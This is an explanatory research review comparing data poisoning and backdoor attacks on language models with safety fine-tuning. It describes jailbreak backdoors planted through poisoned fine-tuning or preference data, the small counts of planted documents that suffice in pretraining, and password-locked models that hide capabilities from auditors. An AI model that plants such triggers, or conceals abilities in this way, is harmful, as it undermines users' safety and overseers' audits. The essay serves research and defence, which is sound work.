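# The technical symmetry between data poisoning attacks and safety fine-tuning

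## How data poisoning and safety fine-tuning work

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model on examples or preferences that show safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. Data poisoning adds examples to a model's training data, without the developer's consent, to change how the model behaves. The two have opposite aims but use the same training step. Someone chooses a kind of input and the answer that should follow it, and training adjusts the model until that answer becomes likely. The same step can make a model refuse a dangerous request or obey a hidden cue. If so, the findings of poisoning research should also apply to safety training, and some of them would be encouraging there, although they are mostly worrying in the context of poisoning.

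### From pretraining to refusal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights to fit a huge collection of text. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the quantity they minimise, the loss, as

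$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, \dots, x_1; \theta),$$

where θ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position *t*. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next.

Olmo 3 7B, a model with openly published training data, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Midtraining, a shorter stage on selected documents, came next and used 100 billion tokens (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

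The result is a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers use supervised fine-tuning. They collect example dialogues and minimise the same loss, but count only the tokens in the assistant's answers. One such example is a dangerous request followed by a refusal. Preference training usually follows, using examples that each contain two answers to the same request. For safety examples, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs in which a human-written refusal is the chosen answer and the model's own response is the rejected one. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate scoring model on people's comparisons and then train the language model to score well.

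Safety examples can be a small part of the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe, which uses 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One safety dataset supplies 10,957 of the supervised examples, or about 0.5%.

A model's refusals should depend on whether a request is actually harmful. When a model refuses a request that merely sounds harmful, developers call the mistake over-refusal.

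### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The cue is called the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is called the payload. Backdoors come from work on image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that did well on ordinary validation images but classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. In language models, a trigger can be a string of characters, a topic, a format or a kind of situation.

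The payload need not look harmful. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks, includes "targeted refusal", in which the trigger makes the model refuse requests it should answer. The paper tests this payload and a jailbreak payload, which produces harmful answers on cue, in Llama-2-13B-Chat using five attack designs. The attacks installed refusals about as readily as they removed them. On average, the planted refusal appeared on 90.1% of test prompts with the trigger and 1.0% without it. For harmful answers, the figures were 89.8% and 10.3%, and the untouched model already gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the trigger-free prompts.

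Attackers can also poison different stages of training, including pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The reversal is especially clear in preference data, where swapping the chosen and rejected answers trains the model to prefer the answers that were originally rejected. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes an attack by Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned human-feedback data so that a trigger made the model give harmful responses to arbitrary requests.

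### The shared objective

For supervised fine-tuning, both practices minimise an expression of this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_o}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_s}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* is the target answer the model should learn to give. $D_o$ is the set of ordinary examples, and $D_s$ is the small special set. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over a set, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer *y* to input *x*. The coefficient λ sets how much the special set counts.

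Li and colleagues write the attacker's problem this way in *BackdoorLLM*, with a "clean" loss and a "backdoor" loss. Two years later, the same lead author published the defender's version in *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the expression, renames the second term the "functional task" and uses it to install refusals and access controls.

Safety researchers had arrived at the same form without studying backdoors. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes fine-tuning on 256 safety examples with weight α = 0.2 and on ordinary instructions with weight 1 − α = 0.8. Dividing the combined loss by 0.8 leaves the optimal parameters θ unchanged and gives the expression above with λ = 0.25.

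A poisoner who only slips examples into someone else's data cannot set λ directly. If training counts every example equally, *M* special examples among *N* ordinary ones give λ = *M*/*N*. This is nearly the poison rate, which is the planted examples' share of all the data; the poison count is *M* itself. λ matters much only when the two terms compete, and a large model can often satisfy both because it can tell the special inputs from the ordinary ones. Even a small λ then rewards fitting the special set, so an attack on a dataset ten times larger may not need ten times as many planted examples, although keeping λ the same would require them.

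### Four kinds of example

In a toy dataset, each request is either harmless or harmful, and a cue is either present or absent, giving four kinds of input. The table shows four ways to fill in the target answers without changing the inputs.

| Input | Jailbreak backdoor | Refusal backdoor | Safety switch | Ordinary safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no cue | answer | answer | answer | answer |
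| Harmless, cue | answer | refuse | answer | answer |
| Harmful, no cue | refuse | refuse | answer | refuse |
| Harmful, cue | answer | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The jailbreak backdoor and the safety switch differ only in the two harmful rows, where the targets are swapped, and the arithmetic is the same for both. Suppose a model has just two replies, "answer" and "refuse", and an attacker starts from a safe model that picks the right one with probability 0.98 in every row. In three rows of the jailbreak column, the target is the reply the model already favors, so each has a loss of −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. In the last row the target has probability 0.02, for a loss of about 3.91. With λ = 1 the total is 3.93, almost all of it from the last row, so training mainly pushes the model to change its reply there.

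A defender might start from a model that answers everything with probability 0.98. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions such a model, a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. In the safety-switch column, three rows again have a loss of 0.02 each and the last has a loss of 3.91, so the total is the same as before. The expression has no term for whether the unlikely answer is good.

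For a given request, ordinary safety fine-tuning uses the same target response whether or not the cue is present. That response depends on how harmful the request is, so if this training has a trigger at all, the trigger is a kind of situation.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested the two harmful rows of the jailbreak column on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmful requests that contained a cue and were answered harmfully, and 100 that lacked the cue and were refused. A GPT-4 judge then scored the model's responses to 330 harmful requests. The share with the worst possible score was 63.3% with the cue and 4.2% without it, against 1.8% for the original model. When they instead trained on 100 harmful examples with no cue and no refusals, the share on requests without the cue was 91.8%. The refusals in the cue-free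 row had largely confined the harmful behaviour to requests with the cue. A survey of such attacks, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes a poisoned dataset that covers the whole column: harmful answers when the trigger is present, refusals when it is absent, and ordinary tasks to preserve usefulness.

Contrasting rows can help a model learn a behaviour as well as confine it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists were written by a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German, and every prompt contained the same first name. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written by a copy without that instruction, for prompts without the name. The model trained on the combined data answered in German on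 72.0% of prompts that contained the name and on none of the others.

They explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the data can't separate their contributions, and training tends to attribute the effect to the task. Adding clean examples of the task without the name rules that out, so training attributes the effect to the name instead. Teaching German through number lists that contain no German is an unusual setup, but a small digit classifier trained on plainly mislabelled images showed the same pattern. After training on images with a white patch and the label 7, it classified only 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding correctly labelled images without the patch raised that share to 60.5%.

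In safety training, the examples of ordinary behaviour help determine which feature of the input triggers a refusal. Developers who look only at the refusals in their dataset will miss how these other examples affect when the model refuses.

### Three predictions for safety behaviour

If the likeness runs deeper than the formula, poisoning research makes predictions about safety behaviour that experiments can check.

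Attack studies, including *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), suggest that the number of planted examples matters far more than their share of the dataset. If safety fine-tuning works the same way, a safe behaviour should need only a modest number of good examples, even as the model and its dataset grow. However, Qi and colleagues contrast the "thousands or millions" of data points used in safety tuning with the hundred or fewer harmful examples that undid it. That contrast is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because developers may use more examples than they need.

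Another prediction is that a safe behaviour, once in place, should outlast later training that has some other purpose. Gu and colleagues retrained their American sign classifier on Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. However, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that simple realignment (further training on safe answers) can eliminate many planted backdoors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* also reports large reductions from alignment examples. Realignment targets the planted behaviour, while the prediction concerns training that does not, such as a customer's fine-tuning on summaries or code, so a fair test has to separate the two kinds of training.

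The remaining prediction is that ordinary tests will miss the conditions on which safe behaviour depends. An audit without the cue would have found a harmfulness rate of only 4.2% in the backdoored model of Qi and colleagues, which would have made it look almost safe. Safety fine-tuning could likewise produce a model that refuses every harmful request in a test because the test prompts resemble its training prompts in wording, language or format, but answers the same requests in another form. Its developers would see a perfect score and have no reason to suspect that its refusals depend on how a request is presented.

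### Where the likeness could break

An attacker and a developer differ in what they control. A developer chooses the whole dataset, can add contrasting examples wherever the model errs, and can train again. Someone who plants documents on the web controls only a small share of the data, gets one attempt, and has to avoid notice. The loss does not depend on who wrote an example, so authorship can affect the model only through the examples each party can supply. The developer does not always have the advantage. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the attacker runs the entire training procedure, and in that of Qi and colleagues, the attacker is a paying customer who uploads the fine-tuning data.

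Secrecy seems to separate data poisoning from safety fine-tuning more clearly, though some safety methods also use hidden triggers. Attackers hide their triggers, while a developer can publish a list of what the model should refuse. But in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) compare safety examples to poison and keep their protective cue secret from users. *Backdoor4Good* describes beneficial triggers as typically transparent, but then specifies triggers that end users cannot see. Secrecy matters most for testing, because an auditor who knows the cue can include it in the test prompts.

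The most serious difference seems to be the breadth of the condition and the payload. The jailbreak backdoor of Qi and colleagues has a narrow condition, three added words, and a broad payload, compliance with almost any harmful request. Refusal training instead teaches a short, stereotyped reply to an open-ended class of situations that share no surface feature. A few examples are enough to teach a three-word trigger, but not to teach the difference between a question about drug safety and a request for help in misusing drugs. A model that defines the harmful class too broadly will refuse benign requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports this problem with instruction tuning, which lowered attack success but also raised refusals of benign prompts.

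How well the comparison with poisoning holds depends largely on what the model learned in pretraining. If it already has an internal feature that tracks harmfulness, a few examples may be enough to connect refusal to that feature, and learning to refuse harmful requests takes hardly more examples than learning to respond to a narrow trigger. If it doesn't, fine-tuning has to teach the boundary between harmful and harmless requests case by case, and the predictions drawn from poisoning should fail, starting with the prediction that a small number of examples is enough.

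Developers can mostly train a model to respond correctly to a broad condition, such as whether a request is harmful. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), 94.67% of its responses to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused none of the benign requests. On Anthropic's own site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, 99.53% were harmless, and the model refused 0.34% of benign requests. In many of the failures without the system prompt, the model declined the explicit request but then gave practical detail close to what was asked for.

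## Experiments that install safe behaviour with a trigger

A developer can deliberately plant a backdoor that makes a model refuse when the trigger appears. Several research groups have built such protective backdoors since 2024, some by following an attacker's method almost exactly. Their experiments are the most direct test of whether poisoning methods also work for defenders.

### BackdoorAlign

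Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by uploading their own examples, and a few harmful examples can destroy the model's refusals. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *BackdoorAlign*, the final version of their 2024 paper on a secret safety cue, gave the company a defence that works like this:

1. A customer uploads 100 harmful requests with harmful answers.
2. The company adds 11 harmful requests with refusals, one for each of 11 categories of harm. In front of each it puts a secret prompt of 150 random tokens.
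3. The company fine-tunes the model on all 111 examples.
4. Whenever someone uses the model, the company puts the secret prompt in front of the query, whether or not the query is harmful. Users never see it.

The training minimises the objective that attackers and defenders share, with the customer's 100 examples in place of the ordinary ones and λ = 11/100. Wang and colleagues call their own safety examples "poisoned data".

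An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. The table gives the share of harmful test questions that the model did not refuse.

| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| 100 harmful examples | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| The same, plus 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| The same, plus 11 safety examples with the secret prompt | 3.64% | 14.91% |

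On Llama, the secret prompt brought refusals back almost to their original level. It was less effective on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but still much more effective than ordinary safety examples. Counting refusals by matching a list of phrases can be inaccurate, since a model may decline in unusual words or reply with nonsense, but a GPT-4 judge ranked the four conditions in the same order. On its scale from 1 to 5, Llama's harmfulness was 1.11 originally, 4.68 after the attack, 2.49 with ordinary safety examples and 1.22 with the secret prompt. The paper gives no error bars, because repeating the runs would have cost too much, so the gap between 3.27% and 3.64% may be noise.

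The random tokens have little effect unless training links them to refusal. When the researchers put them in front of queries to the Llama model trained on ordinary safety examples, it failed to refuse 33.09% of harmful questions, against 34.91% without them. Training on 11 safety examples with the tokens, one per category, brought the rate to 3.64%, while it took about 300 ordinary safety examples to get a similar result (4.73%). The rate rose to 7.64% when the 11 examples were chosen at random, and to 20.73% when a language model wrote them. So even with an artificial cue, the examples had to represent the range of harm the model should refuse.

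### Why the attack data can help the defence

Wang and colleagues suggest that the customer's harmful examples could strengthen the backdoor, and a small calculation shows how. If the model cannot tell the company's 11 requests from the customer's 100, and refuses all of them with the same probability *p*, the loss is −100 ln(1 − *p*) − 11 ln *p*. This is smallest at *p* = 11/111, so a fully trained model would refuse about one harmful request in ten. If the 11 requests carry a secret prompt, the model can fit all 111 examples by learning a refusal probability close to 1 with the prompt and close to 0 without it. The customer's examples show that harmful requests without the prompt get answers, so the prompt best explains the refusals. The clean number lists in the experiment of Clarke and colleagues had the same effect, tying German to a first name.

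The results were less extreme in real models. After fine-tuning with ordinary safety examples, Llama still refused about 65% of harmful questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo 40%, probably because the fine-tuning was short and left some of their earlier safety training intact.

However, the defence also works without harmful data. Fine-tuning Llama on 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries raised its non-refusal rate from 3.27% to 6.55%, and the protective backdoor lowered it to 0.73%. The backdoor also reduced Llama's rate from 89.45% to 0.36% under an attack whose examples contain no harmful content but give the model a new, obedient identity. Since Wang and colleagues did not isolate the contribution of the harmful examples, the strengthening effect remains a plausible hypothesis.

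It is less obvious why the model still answers harmless queries, which also arrive with the secret prompt. None of the 111 examples shows a harmless request with the prompt, so the model could have learned to refuse every request that follows the prompt. The researchers' explanation is that the model already answered harmless requests and refused harmful ones. Eleven examples are enough to strengthen that refusal but too few to teach the model to refuse harmless requests as well. General benchmarks support this. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama scored 51.88% with the defence and 51.19% originally. But such benchmarks aren't designed to include harmless requests that sound harmful, so over-refusal could have risen unnoticed.

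### When the secret gets out

BackdoorAlign assumes that the company controls both the fine-tuning and every later query. A customer who knew the secret prompt could also put it in front of the harmful examples, and it would then no longer distinguish the 11 safety examples from the 100 harmful ones. Wang and colleagues therefore chose random tokens, which a customer can't easily guess. Readable prompts worked nearly as well, and one written by GPT-4 gave a non-refusal rate of 7.27%.

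Releasing the model's weights defeats the defence more simply, because anyone can then run the model without the prompt. Without it, the defended Llama failed to refuse 26.18% of harmful questions. People can also fine-tune the model again without the safety examples the company would have added.

Yet the 26.18% without the prompt is far below the undefended model's 94.91%, and somewhat below the 34.91% for ordinary safety examples. Although the model was trained on 100 harmful answers without the prompt and 11 refusals with it, it still refused about 74% of harmful questions when the prompt was absent. An attacker would count such heavy leakage from a backdoor as a failure, but it gives a defender a second layer of protection.

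### The same construction in reverse

BackdoorAlign uses a secret prompt to turn refusals on, which is nearly the reverse of the experiment by Qi and colleagues, where a cue turned them off.

| | Cue for harmful answers (Qi and colleagues) | Cue for refusals (BackdoorAlign) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Training requests with the cue | 100, answered | 11, refused |
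| Training requests without the cue | 100, refused | 100, answered |
| Harmful answers in tests with the cue | 63.3% | 3.64% |
| Harmful answers in tests without the cue | 4.2% | 26.18% |

Both cues worked. The percentages are not directly comparable, because Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst possible score, while BackdoorAlign's figures include every answer without a refusal phrase.

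The two experiments are not symmetric, because both started with a model that already refused harmful requests. In the attack, the model only had to keep refusing when the cue was absent, so the harmful behaviour appeared only with the cue. In the defence, fine-tuning on the customer's data had to remove the refusals, and it only partly succeeded. The frequent refusals without the cue in BackdoorAlign may therefore reflect Llama's earlier safety training more than any tendency of safe behaviour to spread. An exact counterpart to the attack would start from a helpful-only model, teach it to refuse on cue, and measure how often it refused without the cue.

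### Backdoor4Good

*Backdoor4Good* (Li et al., March 2026) turns protective backdoors into a general scheme. In its formula, a model with such a backdoor responds to an input *x* with *U*(*x*) when *A*(*T*, *x*) = 1, and with *f*(*x*) when *A*(*T*, *x*) = 0.

*T* is the trigger, and *A* is the activation mechanism, which equals 1 when the input *x* contains the trigger. *U* is the utility function, meaning the behaviour the developer wants when the trigger is present, and *f* is the model's ordinary behaviour. If *U* is harmful compliance, the formula also describes the attack of Qi and colleagues.

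The researchers used four tasks: refusing harmful requests, replying in a set style, giving medical answers only in an authorised mode, and stating who configured the model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B on each task, using 200 examples with a trigger in the system prompt and 200 without.

In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the trigger produced the intended behaviour on essentially every test prompt. The two exceptions were both with Gemma, where the trigger worked on 94% of prompts for the style task and 82% for the medical access task. Without the trigger, the behaviour appeared on at most 4% of prompts. The researchers report little loss of general ability, though Qwen's accuracy on a sentiment recognition test ranged from 72% to 86% depending on which task it had learned.

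These results are excellent for a backdoor, but a low refusal rate without the trigger is a strange goal for a safety measure. In the paper's example, the model refuses to help build an app for evading speed cameras when the trigger is present, and helps when it is absent. Li and colleagues label the second response "undesired behavior". Across the four models, refusals appeared on 0% to 2% of test prompts without the trigger. If those prompts were harmful, as in the example, the training made the model safe only when the trigger was present. BackdoorAlign, which also produces some refusals without the trigger, would protect users better when the trigger is missing.

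The scheme needs little data. Li and colleagues report that 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for near-perfect activation on all four tasks in Llama 3.1 and Qwen, although 20 is not among the sample sizes they list (10, 50, 100 and 200). Gemma did worse with the smallest sets but caught up with more data, particularly on refusals and identity. Lengthening the trigger from 5 to 30 tokens mostly made little difference, whereas BackdoorAlign kept improving up to about 150 tokens. This may be because BackdoorAlign mixed its 11 examples with 100 with the opposite answer, while *Backdoor4Good* used equal numbers, so BackdoorAlign needed a more conspicuous trigger.

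To test durability, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on data unrelated to the triggers. The behaviours often survived training on Dolly, a collection of general instructions and answers, but training on code weakened some of them. Li and colleagues regard these failures as orderly because the triggered behaviour faded rather than becoming erratic. Fading is harmless for a writing style, but when refusals fade, the model goes back to answering harmful requests. In certain models, the safety behaviour was more sensitive to later training than the other behaviours. Li and colleagues call their backdoors tamper-resistant, but these tests did not include deliberate attempts to remove them. They also concede that resistance drops when later training introduces strong or competing system prompts, which an attacker with access to fine-tuning could easily arrange.

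When the researchers put all four backdoors into one model, Llama 3.1 and Qwen kept nearly perfect activation on every task. In Gemma, refusal, identity and style still worked, but the medical access trigger became much less reliable than when it was trained alone. The researchers conclude that stronger behaviours can suppress weaker ones. A developer who adds a new protective backdoor would have to test the old ones again.

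### Whether good triggers are transparent

Li and colleagues call beneficial triggers "typically transparent and semantically meaningful", but end users can't see the trigger in any of the four tasks, and the paper's overview of the framework describes a secret key. Secrecy is part of the purpose of the identity task, because someone who stole the model could block the trigger if they knew it.

A weaker version of the claim might hold, in which auditors, but not users, can see the trigger. A readable trigger would help an auditor who can see the system prompt, but that access depends on the owner's willingness to disclose the prompt, not on any property of the backdoor. An attacker could also put a readable phrase in the same place.

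The activation mechanism *A* is harder to inspect than it looks in the formula. In the experiments, the model learns during fine-tuning when to switch, with no separate matching step, although Li and colleagues write that *A* can be as simple as matching a string. *A* is therefore whatever the model learned, and knowing the intended trigger doesn't reveal which other inputs would also activate it. Their experiments show that the triggers are reliable but don't test the claim that they are auditable. Li and colleagues leave tools for finding a model's triggers and checking them against declared policies to future work.

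### Keys, passwords and ownership marks

Other researchers have used the same construction to control who can use a model's knowledge. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer medical questions only when the system prompt contains a key, a string of 10 random tokens that they "designed as a backdoor trigger". Training pairs a detailed answer with a refusal and teaches the model to prefer the answer when the key is present and the refusal when it is absent. In tests on medical and general questions, the version based on Llama 3 8B gave the right kind of response 99.8% of the time.

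SudoLM trains a model to answer restricted requests when a key is present and refuse them otherwise. A jailbreak backdoor has the same training targets, so the two share a payload as well as a training method. In SudoLM, however, the model's owner consents to this behaviour and gives the key to people with a legitimate need, such as doctors.

Liu and colleagues also tried random wrong keys, ten each at lengths of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and the models refused every time. They conclude that only an exact match works. But random keys share almost nothing with the real one, so the test is weak evidence that a nearly correct key would fail. They warn that a leaked key could lead to misuse, and because their key is fixed, it is difficult to replace.

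In password-locked models, the trigger controls access to an ability instead of a topic. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one otherwise. They wanted to know whether an auditor without the password could still bring out the hidden ability.

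Fine-tuning usually unlocked the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations on one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Small models that had learned the lock from scratch took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it through fine-tuning.

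These results suggest that triggers like those in SudoLM and BackdoorAlign can restrict people who only send queries but give weak protection against people who can fine-tune. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a password lock may be a simpler rule than the ones behind abilities hidden for other reasons. They also did not try to make their locks resist fine-tuning, so a lock designed to do so might hold up better.

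Proof of ownership is the oldest of these beneficial uses. *R-CoT* (2026) credits Adi and colleagues with introducing it in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018). An owner trains a model to give an unusual response to a secret trigger and can later check whether a suspected copy responds the same way. A survey, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), describes this as repurposing the backdoor mechanism.

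The vocabulary has hardly changed. *EverTracer* (2025) describes owners creating a "poisoned dataset", which pairs triggered inputs with a chosen output and all other inputs with normal responses. It measures success as the share of triggered inputs that produce the expected output, as a study of attacks would. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) analyses a backdoor attack whose payload is a single word of agreement, then proposes that model providers use the same response as a fingerprint.

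Owners also need fingerprints to last, since a thief may fine-tune the stolen model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fingerprints from earlier poisoning methods were hard to recover after extensive fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the triggers were too short to form a reliable link, so its method combines secret text with an instruction to make the link last. A planted behaviour may therefore not survive fine-tuning, even when its designer wants it to.

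### From planted cues to ordinary refusals

Across these experiments, the same kind of training data installs refusals, harmful answers, access rights and signatures, which is strong evidence that the mechanism can serve both attacks and safety. The experiments don't show that ordinary safety training installs a backdoor. In each case the researchers chose a cue, put it in every example of the behaviour they wanted to trigger and then tested the model with it, whereas ordinary safety data contains no deliberately placed cue.

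Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused harmful requests before BackdoorAlign gave it 11 more refusals, and the models in *Backdoor4Good* had been through instruction tuning. The experiments therefore show only that a few examples can attach a familiar behaviour to a new cue. Teaching a model which requests are harmful in the first place could take far more, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would work when developers first train a pretrained model to be safe.

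In its appendix, *Backdoor4Good* describes a safety trigger as a sensitive phrase within the harmful request, which would be much closer to ordinary refusal training, but its experiments use an artificial token in the system prompt. To show that ordinary refusals work like a backdoor, researchers would have to find a cue that nobody planted and show that the refusals depend on it more than on the harm in the request.

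## Experiments on how many examples it takes

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. On that assumption, larger models seem harder to poison, because they train on more data and the attacker has to plant more documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption by increasing the size of the model and its dataset while keeping the number of planted documents fixed.

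### 250 documents in pretraining

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They ran each of the eight combinations of size and training data with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents and three random seeds, which makes 72 models.

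Each planted document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. A poisoned model should therefore continue a text normally until the trigger appears and then write gibberish. Unlike a jailbreak, a gibberish payload can be measured during pretraining, before the model has learned to refuse anything.

The measure was perplexity, which for a passage of *T* tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, \dots, x_1)\Big).$$

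A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

With 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

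The 250 planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest, a share about 22 times as large. In the charts that Anthropic published with its summary of the study, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the other models. The smallest model was therefore slightly harder to poison, though it should have been the easiest if the share determined success.

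The researchers tried only three counts of planted documents, so 250 is not a sharp threshold. In the 7B and 13B models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 had been planted, so the runs with 100 may have ended just before the behaviour appeared.

Model size and data size grew together in the main comparison, so larger models might learn from fewer examples, and this could hide a dilution effect from the additional clean text. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) give some support for this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend. But the runs with half and double the data kept model size fixed, and the gibberish still appeared after about the same number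 of planted documents, so dilution was weak, at least over a fourfold range of data.

### Language switching and gradient steps

Souly and colleagues also tested which features of the data mixture matter, using a setup that needed less compute. They resumed pretraining from saved copies of Pythia 6.9B, an openly published model, with a new payload in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. They measured attack success as the share of triggered continuations that changed language. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on.

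The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. The researchers poisoned copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, using the same learning rate for each. (A batch is the group of examples, here 1,024, used for one update of the weights.) All three copies learned the behaviour after about four fully poisoned batches.

The model did need more planted examples when they made up a larger share of each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because it has to take a certain number of successive updates (gradient steps) on poisoned data. When planted examples make up 10% of each batch, 500 of them are spread over about five batches and contribute to five updates. At 50%, they fit in one batch and contribute to only one update.

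This hypothesis, which the researchers leave for further work, would explain why the count matters in pretraining. Planted documents are so sparse in a huge corpus that nearly every one falls in a different batch, which makes the number of planted documents almost equal to the number of poisoned updates. Clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so they do little to reverse those updates.

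### The same count in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the researchers returned to the jailbreak backdoor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful questions paired with refusals, and harmful questions containing the trigger paired with harmful answers. The number of refusals always equalled the number of triggered answers. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success, measured as the share of triggered harmful questions that the model answered.

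They fitted an equation to these results, with β for the poison count and *n* for the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

As *n* grows, success stays the same if β rises just enough to keep $0.86^{\beta}\ln n$ constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln *n* by 5/3, so the attacker needs ln(5/3)/ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4, more planted examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data, so this equation summarizes the range they tested but is a poor basis for extrapolation.

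The number of planted examples needed also depends on the training settings. Teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages with more than 80% success took between 50 and 90 planted examples at all three dataset sizes. With 1,000 examples in total, changing the learning rate raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

The fine-tuning data contained as many refusals as triggered answers, but this doesn't show that safe behaviour needs equally few examples, because the model already refused harmful requests, as in the attack of Qi and colleagues. Souly and colleagues had removed any question that it would answer. The added refusals may also have made the model refuse more harmless requests. On 100 questions from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the original model refused 6%, a model fine-tuned without planted examples refused 29%, and one fine-tuned with 100 planted examples among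 1,000 refused 39%. With so few questions, the difference between 29% and 39% could be chance.

### A theory of small poison shares

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical account of backdooring, motivated partly by the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant. In the paper's model, an attacker shifts a fraction π of one class of inputs by a trigger of strength α and changes their labels. Seddik and Seddik calculate how strong the trigger must be as π shrinks.

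The required trigger strength depends on whether the network learns new features. If its features are fixed, the classifier can respond to the trigger only in proportion to the trigger's strength α. Success then depends on πα², so the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If the network can adapt a feature to the trigger, that feature becomes a trigger detector with a quadratic response. Success then depends on πα⁴, so the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4).

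In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the planted share fell 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. The theory predicts that a network with fixed features would need a trigger 4.7 times as strong to offset that fall, while one that learns features would need a trigger 2.2 times as strong. This explains why a smaller share hinders an attacker less than expected, but the theory still predicts a need for a stronger trigger, and Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. Their trigger may have been stronger than necessary at every size. Seddik and Seddik analysed a single artificial neuron and tested their predictions on synthetic data and small images, so applying their theory to language models is a large extrapolation.

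### When the number changes

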